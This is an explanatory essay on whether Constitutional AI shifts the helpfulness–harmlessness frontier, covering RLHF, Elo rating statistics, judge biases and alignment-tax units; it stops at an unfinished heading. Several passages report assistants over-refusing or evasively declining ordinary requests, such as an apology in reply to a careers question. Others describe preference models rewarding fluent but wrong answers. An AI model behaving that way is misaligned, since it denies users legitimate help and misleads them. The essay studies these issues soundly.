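# Does Constitutional AI Improve Helpfulness and Harmlessness Together, and What Is the Gain Worth in Compute?

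## The claim and the terms it uses

Constitutional AI is a method for training chat assistants in which a language model, following a short list of written principles, does part of the judging that people would otherwise do. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2022 with a claim about helpfulness and harmlessness, two qualities that had seemed to conflict. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) to compare chat models on each quality separately. Among models rated equally helpful, the workers rated those trained on the principles less harmful than those trained on human judgements alone.

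Anthropic has made this claim in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, from 2022, is that the new models are "less harmful at a given level of helpfulness". The stronger form appears in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, an April 2023 policy memo that shares the paper's title. The memo presents the paper's graph as a Pareto improvement, a change that makes something better and nothing worse, and describes the new model as both more helpful and more harmless than one trained the standard way. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a post from May 2023, says more cautiously that the method "can" produce such a result. The weaker claim doesn't imply the stronger one, because a model can be less harmful than equally helpful models and still be less helpful than the best models.

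Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI* (2023), a blog post for lay readers, adds in a footnote that the new models on the same graph are also less helpful at a given level of harmlessness, though its author thinks the good effect is larger. The graph is evidently easy to misdescribe. If each method offers a range of models along a falling trade-off curve, a curve that lies above another also lies to its right, so where the curves overlap, the new models can't be both more harmless at a given level of helpfulness and less helpful at a given level of harmlessness.

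### From predicting text to answering requests

All the models in the comparison started with pretraining, in which a network learns from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early set of Anthropic's models. The largest had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and the models learned from 400 billion word fragments, mostly from web pages and books. A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but it has no particular tendency to help whoever is typing until further training supplies one.

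In an example from the 2022 paper, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One possible reply does what the user asked and recommends an app for the job. Another, "I can't answer that", is evasive because it declines without engaging with the request or giving a reason. A third also declines, but it engages with the request by explaining that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy, advising against it and mentioning the legal trouble it could bring.

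Over-refusal means refusing an acceptable request. It is a different fault from evasiveness, but one reply can have both. For example, when asked what the best career path is for a woman, an earlier Anthropic model replied only with an apology and a statement that it was unable to respond.

Askell and colleagues defined a helpful assistant as one that clearly attempts the task, as long as the task isn't harmful, and a harmless assistant as one that avoids giving offence and politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts. The experiments used looser measures. Helpfulness was how well crowdworkers thought a reply served an ordinary request, and harmlessness was how well they thought it avoided harm in conversations written to provoke harmful replies. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what the two words meant, and when its researchers labelled some of the same pairs of replies, they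 agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

The standard way of turning such judgements into behaviour was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out Anthropic's version in April of that year. People see two replies to the same prompt and choose one. From many thousands of these choices the developers train a preference model, a second network that reads a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, and they adjust it until the chosen reply in each pair tends to get the higher number. The assistant then writes replies to a large set of prompts, the preference model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The algorithm maximises

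$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the preference model's score and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the assistant's behaviour has drifted from that of the model it started as. Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without the penalty altogether. In practice, then, the score was nearly the whole objective, and any quirk in the human choices behind it could pass straight into the assistant.

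In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a language model chooses between the two replies instead of a person. It reads the conversation, both replies and one principle, then answers a multiple-choice question about which reply fits the principle better. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Constitutional AI used this method only for harmlessness, and people still made the choices about helpfulness, so the resulting preference model was a hybrid.

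The constitution is the list of principles. Under one of them, the better reply is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Sixteen principles guided these comparisons, and another sixteen guided an earlier stage in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. The explained refusal in the wifi example is one of those rewrites. Bai and colleagues say they picked the principles in an ad hoc way for research. They chose the word "constitution" partly to make the point that a developer can't avoid adopting some set of principles, even if they remain implicit in the labels. Anthropic has since used the word for longer documents, but the 2022 claim is based on the short research list. The 2023 constitution for Claude, Anthropic's commercial assistant, drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service,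 and a new version followed in January 2026.

### Why helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted

Some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness follows from their definitions. Askell and colleagues had pointed out that an assistant asked to help with a harmful activity can't fully serve both the user and everyone else. The April 2022 study found more conflict than that, and a good part of it seems to come from how Anthropic collected the data.

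In the study, crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. For helpfulness, they asked the models for advice or for help with a task, and at each turn picked the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they used red-teaming, which meant trying to provoke the models into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and at each turn picked the *more harmful* reply. Each conversation continued from the reply the worker picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve while red-teaming conversations got worse. The core dataset held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

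To see how far the two sets disagreed, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on mixtures running from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of ten percentage points, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. Preference models trained on only one kind of data matched the human choices on the other kind far less often than random guessing would. A preference model that had learned nothing relevant about harm would score about 50 percent on the red-teaming comparisons, so one that scores well below that has learned something that leads it to prefer the replies people rejected. In helpfulness data, a reply that does the job usually beats one that doesn't, so a preference model trained on that data alone would presumably favour the reply with the app in the wifi example and make the same mistake on many other harmful requests.

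Mixing the data largely solved this problem in the preference models, especially the larger ones. Bai and colleagues also tried weighting errors on harmlessness ten times as heavily as errors on helpfulness. Compared with equal weights, this lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in a preference model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. They guess that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and can then apply the right standard to each.

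Training assistants against these scores also rewarded evasion. "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and a model only has to recognise that the request is harmful to give that answer. Being helpful requires much more. Earlier in the project, many of the assistants recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Harmlessness scores had risen to the upper tail of the range covered by the human comparisons, while helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

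A better reply to a harmful request would explain what is wrong with the request and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator", but a model had little chance to learn this from their data. When a worker compared the reply containing the app with "I can't answer that", the worker marked the app as more harmful, so the evasive reply won by default. The data didn't record that an explained refusal would have been better than either. The worker then continued the conversation from the worse reply, so later turns contained hardly any examples of a harmful request handled well. Anthropic's 2023 memo attributes the problem to crowdworkers who "often reward evasive responses", which is slightly unfair because their instructions were to look for the worst reply.

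Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts fixed part of the problem, but crowdworkers judging helpfulness alone still preferred models trained only to be helpful over models trained for both aims. Bai and colleagues attributed some of this gap to their data collection and expected the rest to be real, with caution continuing to "cut into model performance on the margin". Better data could in principle remove the part due to data collection, whether humans or an AI supplied the labels. An improvement by Constitutional AI over these assistants therefore needn't be evidence that AI feedback is better than human feedback.

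### The alignment tax and its units

People who worry about the downsides of safety training usually call them an alignment tax. LessWrong is a forum where much of this vocabulary developed, and its entry *Alignment Tax* defines the term as the extra developer time, extra compute or lost performance that comes with building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax into three kinds: lost performance, the cost of development (researchers, human feedback and computing), and the delay before a model is ready to deploy.

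Technical papers often use "tax" to mean only the loss in performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a suite of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. By that measure the tax can be negative. In the April 2022 study, RLHF lowered the test scores of small models but raised most scores for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Those larger models still showed a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) uses "tax" for the forgetting of pretrained abilities and "trade-off" for a conflict between the aims of alignment. The claim for Constitutional AI is about the trade-off. It is also about the tax only if the term is used broadly enough to count helpfulness given up for harmlessness as lost performance.

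Leike proposes stating the performance tax as compute. If an aligned model needs T percent more computation when answering to get back to the performance of the unaligned one, the tax is T percent. Having to generate two answers every time and keep the better one is a tax of 100 percent. (Generating four answers on a tenth of all tasks should by the same definition be 30 percent; Leike's post has 40, which seems to count all four answers instead of the three extra ones.)

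This unit is useful because computation has a price. A developer can budget for a method equivalent to a tenth more computing, but can't tell from a drop in rating points whether it can afford a safer method. The unit also allows comparison with a competitor. If a developer has twice the training compute of its nearest rival, a safety method that reduces performance as much as halving that compute would erase the entire lead, while one equivalent to losing a tenth of the compute would leave most of it. Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can switch easily, though he would accept a tax of ten or even a hundred times for AI systems that do alignment research and have no customers to lose.

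His unit is compute spent on answering. For a new training method, the natural counterpart is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. Researchers already make such estimates for progress on capability tests. Constitutional AI is harder to assess this way because helpfulness and harmlessness are both measured by raters' preferences, and more compute does not necessarily improve both ratings.

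Two questions remain. The first is whether the frontier moved, meaning the best combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness that a method can reach with a given amount of compute. The new models might instead be at a more cautious point on the old frontier. If the frontier did move, the second question is how much training compute the old method would have needed to reach the new one, if any amount would have been enough.

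## What a preference Elo score measures

Anthropic plotted helpfulness and harmlessness in Elo points, a unit borrowed from chess. Arpad Elo designed the system to rate players by their wins and losses. When researchers apply it to language models, a game consists of two replies to the same message, and the winner is the reply that the rater prefers. If model A has rating $E_A$ and model B has rating $E_B$, the predicted win rate is

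$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}}$$

Two models with equal Elo ratings each win half of their comparisons with each other. A lead of 50 points corresponds to a win rate of 57 percent, 100 points to 64 percent and 200 points to 76 percent.

The rating depends on how often raters prefer a model, not how strongly. Anthropic's tests counted every choice as one win. This matters most for harmlessness, because a model loses one comparison whether its reply gives working instructions for a crime or is just slightly ruder than the other reply. A model could get a high harmlessness rating by being a little more polite nearly all the time, even if its few failures were much worse.

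### From choices to ratings

The Elo formula is a rescaled version of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which each competitor has a single strength and the difference between two strengths fixes the odds. The preference models used in RLHF have the same form, with $e$ in place of 10. If the two replies get scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Setting the two expressions equal gives $e^{-(r_A-r_B)} = 10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}$, and taking logarithms gives

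$$E_A-E_B = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,(r_A-r_B) \approx 174\,(r_A-r_B)$$

One unit of preference-model score therefore corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or a win rate of 73 percent. This only converts units, and the converted scores may not match human ratings. In the April 2022 study, Bai and colleagues converted their preference model's scores to Elo during training and found that the result greatly overestimated the ratings from actual crowdworkers. Much of the discrepancy arose because the preference model had scored single replies at the end of existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models under test.

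To get ratings from crowdworkers' choices, they counted the wins for each pair of models and looked for the ratings that made those counts most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For one pair, with $N_A$ wins for A and $N_B$ for B, the quantity to maximise is

$$N_A \log p + N_B \log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the win rate that the Elo formula predicts for A. With only two models, the maximum falls where the predicted win rate equals the observed one, so 640 wins against 360 give a lead of 100 points. With more models, one adds up the expressions for all the pairs and maximises the sum, so results against shared opponents also count towards the comparison of two models that never met. Chess federations traditionally update ratings after each game instead, which gives newer games more weight. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out that this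 makes such ratings depend on the order of the games, while a Bradley-Terry fit weighs them all equally.

The likelihood depends only on differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating changes no prediction, and the zero point is arbitrary. A helpfulness rating of zero therefore doesn't mean a model is useless, and a model rated 200 isn't twice as helpful as one rated 100. In one graph of the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues set zero at SL-CAI, the model that had finished the supervised stage but not yet started reinforcement learning. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, fixes one reference model's score at 1,114, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

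An Elo lead also depends on how undecided votes are counted. Anthropic discarded a comparison when the worker was unsure which reply was better, whereas Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose model A wins 384 of 1,000 comparisons, model B wins 216, and raters are undecided on the other 400. Anthropic's rule gives A a win rate of 64 percent and a lead of 100 Elo points, while Chatbot Arena's rule gives it 58 percent and 59 points.

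### The sampling error in Anthropic's tests

For the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 snapshots, which are copies of the models saved at different points in training. These counts allow a rough estimate of the error. Each comparison involves two snapshots, so if the comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot took part in about 856 for helpfulness and 678 for harmlessness. If the opponents' ratings are also taken as known, the standard error of a rating based on $n$ comparisons with win rate $p$ is

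$$\text{SE} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{near } p=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The standard error of one snapshot's score is about 12 points for helpfulness and 13 for harmlessness. The standard error of the difference between two snapshots is about 1.4 times as large, so a gap has to reach roughly 33 points on helpfulness, or 37 on harmlessness, before a 95 percent interval excludes zero. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, treating models less than 50 points apart as practically tied and a gap of 50 to 150 points as moderate. That rule is for deciding whether a gap is large enough to matter. Whether the gap could be due to chance also depends on the number of comparisons, so a 20-point gap can be real if there are enough of them, and a 100-point gap can be chance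 if there are too few.

The true standard error in Anthropic's tests is larger than 12 or 13 points, mainly because the comparisons weren't independent. In the April 2022 data, a conversation typically contained about four comparisons, all made by one worker on one topic. If those four choices always went the same way, they would carry as much information as one, and the standard errors would double to about 24 and 27 points. The true values are presumably somewhere in between. Workers also differ in taste, and at one stage of that study about 20 of them supplied some 80 percent of the data. Collecting more comparisons from the same people wouldn't remove the effect of their tastes.

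The other simplifications also make the estimate too low. A snapshot with a quarter of the average number of comparisons has twice the standard error. Lopsided contests are less informative than close ones, so the standard error is 17 percent larger at a win rate of 76 percent than at 50 percent. The opponents' ratings are also estimates, which adds more error. Choosing the highest-rated snapshot then introduces an upward bias. If five snapshots are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 12 points, the highest rating will be 14 points too high on average.

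For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two copies of the same model to Chatbot Arena without telling its organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, which is quite an ordinary gap when each score has error bars of about 20 points on either side. But four other models scored between them, so one copy ranked five places above the other.

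Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking. Removing 2 of Chatbot Arena's 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models. In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked around 45th. The swap was possible because the top two were almost tied, since removing two votes hardly changes a rating based on thousands. On MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. The order of nearly tied models is therefore fragile, but wide gaps are much harder to overturn.

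### Prompts, opponents and raters

More votes reduce sampling error, but a model's rating still depends on the tasks and opponents it is compared on. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which model B beats model D 90 percent of the time on one kind of task and 20 percent of the time on another. By the Elo formula, B is 382 points ahead on the first kind and 241 behind on the second. On an equal mixture, B wins 55 percent of the time and leads by 35 points. When the simulated mixture shifted from the first kind of task to the second, retiring D halfway through changed the ranking of the three remaining models. The mixture has also shifted on the real site, where Russian prompts rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024.

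Elo ratings can be unreliable even when answers are marked objectively. *When Elo Lies* (2026) examines the ratings that language models earn on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site that checks solutions against test cases. The same model could get drastically different ratings depending on the choice of contests, the order of submissions and chance.

In Anthropic's tests, the crowdworkers made up the prompts as they went along. The helpfulness ratings therefore depended on what the workers wanted help with, and the harmlessness ratings on how good they were at provoking a model. A model's opponents also affected its prompts, because each conversation continued after the worker chose a response, and the model often had to carry on from something an opponent had written.

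The choice of opponents can affect a ranking even when the prompts stay the same. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared 20 models using the instructions from AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges every model against one fixed opponent. The ranking changed when they changed that opponent. When they instead compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the results, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0 to 96.4 percent. The gain was modest, but the correlation had little room to rise.

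The less consistent the raters are, the smaller the Elo gaps between models. If two models are 200 points apart, the better one wins 76 percent of the time. Replacing a fifth of the votes with coin flips lowers the win rate to 71 percent and the fitted gap to 154 points. Bai and colleagues may have seen something like this when their April 2022 ratings for one family of models came out closer together than in their 2021 paper. They thought the main cause was a change in how the models generated text, but suggested that the workforce might also have changed, or that workers used to better models had come to expect more. The Constitutional AI study later changed the raters' instructions too, telling them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

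### Testing the assumption of a single strength

The formula gives each model one number, so the gaps between models have to add up. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, then A has to lead C by 400, which predicts that A wins 91 percent of the time. Actual preferences may not fit this pattern. Bai and colleagues warned that their scores might not add up this way, and expected two gaps of 2 preference-model units to total less than 4. For example, A might beat B 88 percent of the time and B might beat C equally often, but A might beat C less than the predicted 98 percent of the time. Preferences can even be intransitive, with raters preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of ratings can reproduce.

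Xu and colleagues measured how often AI judges' preferences are intransitive. They took three models at a time, had the judge compare each pair of replies in both orders, and counted the instructions on which this happened. The rate was 4 to 8 percent for GPT-4-Turbo, highest when the three models were about equally good, and 21 to 23 percent for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. When averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contained no cycles among models, although the gaps between models still didn't add up exactly.

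Human votes don't fit the formula exactly either. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley-Terry formula on eight datasets, seven from games such as chess and Go and one from Chatbot Arena with 129 language models. They rejected the formula on all eight. For Chatbot Arena the p-value was 0.001, so if the formula were true, a mismatch at least this large would occur about once in a thousand tests.

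They also measured how well different rating systems predicted the next vote. On Chatbot Arena, Elo had an average error of 0.6607, on a scale where lower is better and coin-flipping scores 0.693. A system with several numbers per model scored 0.6611, and one that used each pair's own record scored 0.6619, so the extra detail did not improve the predictions. Each model was in about 23,000 comparisons on average, which is enough to detect very small departures from the formula. A single strength per model is therefore wrong as an exact description, but it seems to be a good enough approximation for predicting votes. It is less safe to add up gaps along a chain of models to compare two that were never matched directly.

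### Shared tastes and AI judges

Elo scores can predict how often raters will prefer one model to another without showing why. If every rater likes long replies, long-winded models will win consistently, their results can be perfectly transitive and the formula can fit very well, so no test of fit will expose the shared taste. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, yet Bai and colleagues report that the workers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. A preference model trained on such choices strongly favoured a fluent but subtly wrong account of how US presidential elections work over an admission of ignorance. A helpfulness score based on these workers' choices would partly reward sounding well informed.

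With AI judges, researchers can measure such preferences by holding quality constant. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test with pairs of replies that should tie: two identical replies, a reply and a longer version of it, or plain and formatted text. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the reply with a given feature, such as extra length, minus the share against it. A score of 0.2 with no ties means a 60 to 40 split, so a model no better than its rival would gain 70 Elo points from the feature.

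Judges differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length-related bias in three of four judges. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour their own output, and perhaps any text they find easy to predict. Many also favour replies in a certain position. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this bias from favouring either model, but it still shrinks the measured gap between them. If being first adds 200 points, a model that is truly 200 points better wins 91 percent of the time when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, which averages out to a measured lead of about 151 points. *DIAL* (2026) discusses a better remedy, adding a position term to the Bradley-Terry model and estimating it along with the strengths.

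How closely AI judges reproduce human ratings depends a lot on the set-up. *JudgeArena* (2026) used an AI judge to redo 2,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 20 models. The resulting ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 54 points per model. With about 100 votes per model, sampling error alone could account for nearly 30 of those points, so the figure overstates how much the judge's preferences differ from people's. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) builds intervals around AI-judged ratings that are meant to contain the human rating 90 percent of the time. Their median width was 87 points when the judge gave a probability, but 328 when it only named a winner, which is too wide to be useful for most comparisons between methods.

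In *Beyond Poetry* (2026), two AI judges compared five models at writing maqamat, a classical Arabic form of rhymed prose, and agreed on the winner 93.3 percent of the time. Their overall rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring models. But this is weak evidence that people would agree with them, because both judges might favour longer or more polished writing.

### Which comparisons are legitimate

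Two models' Elo scores on one axis can be compared when they come from a single fit to choices by the same group of raters, who followed the same instructions on the same mix of prompts, with enough shared opponents to connect all the models. The comparison shows only which model those raters would choose more often, and a shared preference for longer responses would still favor the wordier one. Anthropic's 24 snapshots broadly meet these conditions on each axis taken separately.

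Elo ratings from different papers aren't directly comparable. A model that appears in both papers can serve as a shared zero point, but this doesn't make a point mean the same thing in each, because one group of raters may be more consistent or may have dealt with ties differently. A lead of 100 points in one paper and 60 in another is therefore poor evidence that the first method works better. To find out, the same raters would need to compare both sets of models.

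Elo points for helpfulness and harmlessness aren't interchangeable, even within the Constitutional AI paper. A 50-point lead means a 57 percent win rate on either scale, but the helpfulness comparisons use ordinary requests and the harmlessness comparisons use attempts to provoke the model. A 50-point gain in harmlessness and a 40-point loss in helpfulness therefore don't combine into a net gain of 10 points. If the harmlessness raters became more consistent, the harmlessness gain would grow and the helpfulness loss would stay the same, even though no model had changed. The order of the models on each scale is more reliable. If one model really is ahead of another on both, moving the zero point or stretching either scale can't reverse that.

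## What counts as a shift of the frontier

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and better on at least one. Many pairs of models can't be ranked this way. For example, a model that helps with everything is more helpful than a cautious one but also more harmful, so neither dominates, and the choice between them depends on how much someone values each quality.

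With the same training method and compute, a developer can get different pairs of helpfulness and harmlessness scores by changing the data mix, the weight on each goal, or the point at which training stops. The method's frontier at that compute is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for keeping self-improving AI systems aligned, similarly describes a frontier between capability and alignment, where different stopping rules and constraint strengths give different points.

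A developer who changes a method's settings and gains helpfulness by giving up some harmlessness, or the reverse, has moved along the frontier. The frontier shifts when a new method reaches combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness that the old method couldn't reach with any settings at the same compute. If the old models were badly tuned, they lay inside the old method's frontier, and tuning them better could look like a shift.

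Suppose the old method's frontier includes three models with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0, 100), (50, 60) and (100, 0) in Elo points. A new model at (60, 70) is beyond that frontier because it beats one of the frontier models, the one at (50, 60), on both axes. But if the only old model available is a poorly tuned one at (40, 30), beating it on both axes proves very little, because a better-tuned old model could do the same.

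A new model at (50, 90) is 30 points more harmless than the old one at the same level of helpfulness. It also dominates the old model, but only at that level. If the new method's most helpful model scores 70 on helpfulness, the old model at (100, 0) is still the best choice for someone who wants only helpfulness. The whole frontier has moved outward only if, for every pair on the old frontier, the new method can reach a pair that dominates it. The new method is better whatever the developer's priorities only if this condition holds.

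In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues plotted snapshots from each training run and described the result as "a rough outline of a pareto frontier for each model". Successive snapshots of one run show the effect of training length, but not what the same method could have done with a different mix of data, so the true frontier of either method may lie further out than its outline.

### Cases that test the definitions

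An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and, as Bai and colleagues put it, completely useless. It can still be on the frontier if no model is more harmless. *MoGU V2* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a defence called ICD, which puts examples of safe behaviour into the prompt. On Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, ICD reduced harmfulness from 1.15 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst. It also reduced usability from 4.12 to 2.68 out of 5, and 94 percent of the replies to harmless requests contained a typical refusal phrase. Any developer can make a model refuse everything with almost no compute, so every method's frontier already includes that point, and a model that reaches it hasn't shifted the frontier.

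Longer reinforcement learning tends to change both scores. If helpfulness rises and harmlessness falls, the model may be moving along the frontier. If both rise, the earlier snapshot had not finished training. Bai and colleagues found that over-trained Constitutional AI models could reply too harshly to harmful prompts, or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of those replies.

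A graph drawn from preference-model scores might not reveal over-training. In the April 2022 study, Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one of the models as the reward for training an assistant. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two models gave the assistant similar scores. After that, the model used as the reward gave higher scores than the other. The frontier on a graph in reward units could therefore keep moving outward after independent judges had stopped seeing much improvement.

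A better pretrained model can improve both scores, but that gain comes from pretraining. Anthropic had improved its pretrained models between the two 2022 papers, so comparing the new models with the assistants from April would have mixed the effect of better pretraining with the effect of Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues avoided this by training new RLHF models for the comparison.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran a particularly clean test of this kind in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They built two models that had the same architecture, pretraining data and training recipe except for the safety training. One model was trained either to comply or to refuse, and the other was rewarded for giving the most helpful reply the safety policy allows. The second method made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about equally safe when the intent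 was plainly harmless or malicious. They also report a substantial gain in helpfulness, but they averaged helpfulness only over replies that a grader had judged safe. The two models gave unsafe replies to different prompts, so the two averages cover replies to somewhat different sets of prompts.

Changing the raters' instructions can move the points on the graph even if every model stays the same. Bai and colleagues think that telling the Constitutional AI raters to prefer less evasive replies lowered the harmlessness scores of the models trained on human feedback to be both helpful and harmless, and raised those of the helpful-only models. That would explain why the two groups scored much closer together than in April. The researchers had also changed the company that supplied the raters, so the instruction may not be the only cause. Comparisons within the Constitutional AI tests are fair,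 but "harmless" now partly means "not evasive", which gives a model that explains its refusals an advantage it wouldn't have had before.

### How much of the trade-off is sorting

The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from separate sets of prompts. A program called a router could send harmful prompts to a cautious model and all others to a helpful one. If it made no mistakes, the combined system would be as helpful as the helpful model and as harmless as the cautious one, so it would dominate both without further training. Part of the trade-off between the two scores therefore comes from errors in telling harmful prompts from the rest. A single network can learn to do this sorting internally, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their larger preference models did.

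They also built a detector that could do the router's job. It measures how far a network's internal activity on a prompt is from its usual activity on ordinary requests. Given a random harmful prompt and a random ordinary one, the best version picked out the harmful one about 85 percent of the time without having seen any harmful examples, and 94 percent of the time after seeing ten. If the detector's scores for each kind of prompt follow bell curves of equal width, a router that catches 90 percent of harmful prompts would also send 43 percent of ordinary requests to the cautious model with the 85 percent detector, but only 18 percent with the 94 percent detector. A better detector therefore shifts the frontier outward, while changing the threshold only moves the system along it.

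Du and colleagues built a router into the network. They trained one variant of a model to answer everything and another to refuse everything, then added small components to the later layers to set how much weight each variant gets. This mixture generates only the first five tokens of a reply, and the original model generates the rest. The table gives harmfulness (lower is better), then usability (higher is better).

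| System | Llama2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.15 / 4.12 | 3.80 / 4.23 | 3.42 / 3.33 |
| ICD | 1.00 / 2.68 | 3.56 / 4.21 | 1.09 / 3.00 |
| SafeDecode | 1.02 / 3.41 | 1.44 / 2.56 | 1.00 / 1.70 |
| MoGU V2 | 1.04 / 4.14 | 1.11 / 4.19 | 1.28 / 3.27 |

MoGU V2 dominates the original Llama2, though its usability is only 0.02 points higher. On Vicuna and Falcon it lost 0.04 and 0.06 points of usability, so it doesn't dominate those original models, even though harmfulness fell by more than two points. Du and colleagues say their system advances the Pareto frontier, and for Vicuna this is plausible, since ICD had almost the same usability and was far more harmful. But their old frontier is incomplete, because they left Self-Examine, a defence in which the model checks its own replies, out of their main usability comparison. Self-Examine reduced Vicuna's harmfulness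 to 1.29.

Sorting can't remove the whole trade-off, because the user's intent is unclear from some prompts. One example from Yuan and colleagues asks for the electrical details of igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 metres away. A display technician and someone building a bomb could type the same words, so a router that can only answer fully or refuse will fail one of them. Yuan and colleagues' training method multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, while general advice with a pointer to the fireworks safety standards might get 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The model therefore learns to give replies between a full answer and a refusal, which the router can't do.

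*OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that varies the intent behind a request while keeping the task the same, also found failures that don't fit a single trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Some models gave unsafe answers even when they kept to abstract terms, and some changed their behaviour after a minor paraphrase. Correcting these failures could improve safety without reducing helpfulness, but averages over separate prompt sets can hide them.

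### What survives a change of scale

Dominance depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change under any rescaling that preserves that order, such as converting Elo ratings into win rates against a fixed reference. The same is true of comparisons at matched helpfulness and of whether one whole frontier lies outside another. Such rescaling can, however, change the shape of a frontier.

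Suppose raters prefer model A to a reference model 90 percent of the time and model B 50 percent of the time. Relative to the reference, A has an Elo rating of +382 and B has a rating of 0. A system that chooses between them at random for each prompt wins 70 percent of its comparisons with the reference. This corresponds to +147, not to the midpoint of 191. (The rating also depends on the opponent. Against A, the random mixture wins 30 percent of the time, which would put it at about +235.)

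Now suppose that A wins 90 percent on helpfulness and 50 percent on harmlessness, while B has the opposite scores. On a graph of win rates, the random mixtures of A and B form a straight line between them. On an Elo graph they form a curve that bends towards the origin and passes through (147, 147). A new model at (170, 170) wins 73 percent on both axes, which no random mixture of A and B can match. It could still look like a poor compromise on the Elo graph, because it lies below the straight line between A and B. Anyone can mix two existing models this way without training anything, so a new method ought to beat the mixtures as well as the models themselves.

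Measures of efficiency have the same problem. *SAHOO* divides the gain in capability by the loss of alignment. Suppose one model gains 100 Elo points for one unit of alignment loss and another gains 382 points for three units. The second looks more efficient, with 127 points per unit against 100. In win rates against the starting model, however, the gains are 14 and 40 percentage points, so the first is slightly more efficient, with 14 points per unit against 13.3. Elo graphs can show that a frontier has shifted, but the apparent size of the shift depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

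### Young's geometric account

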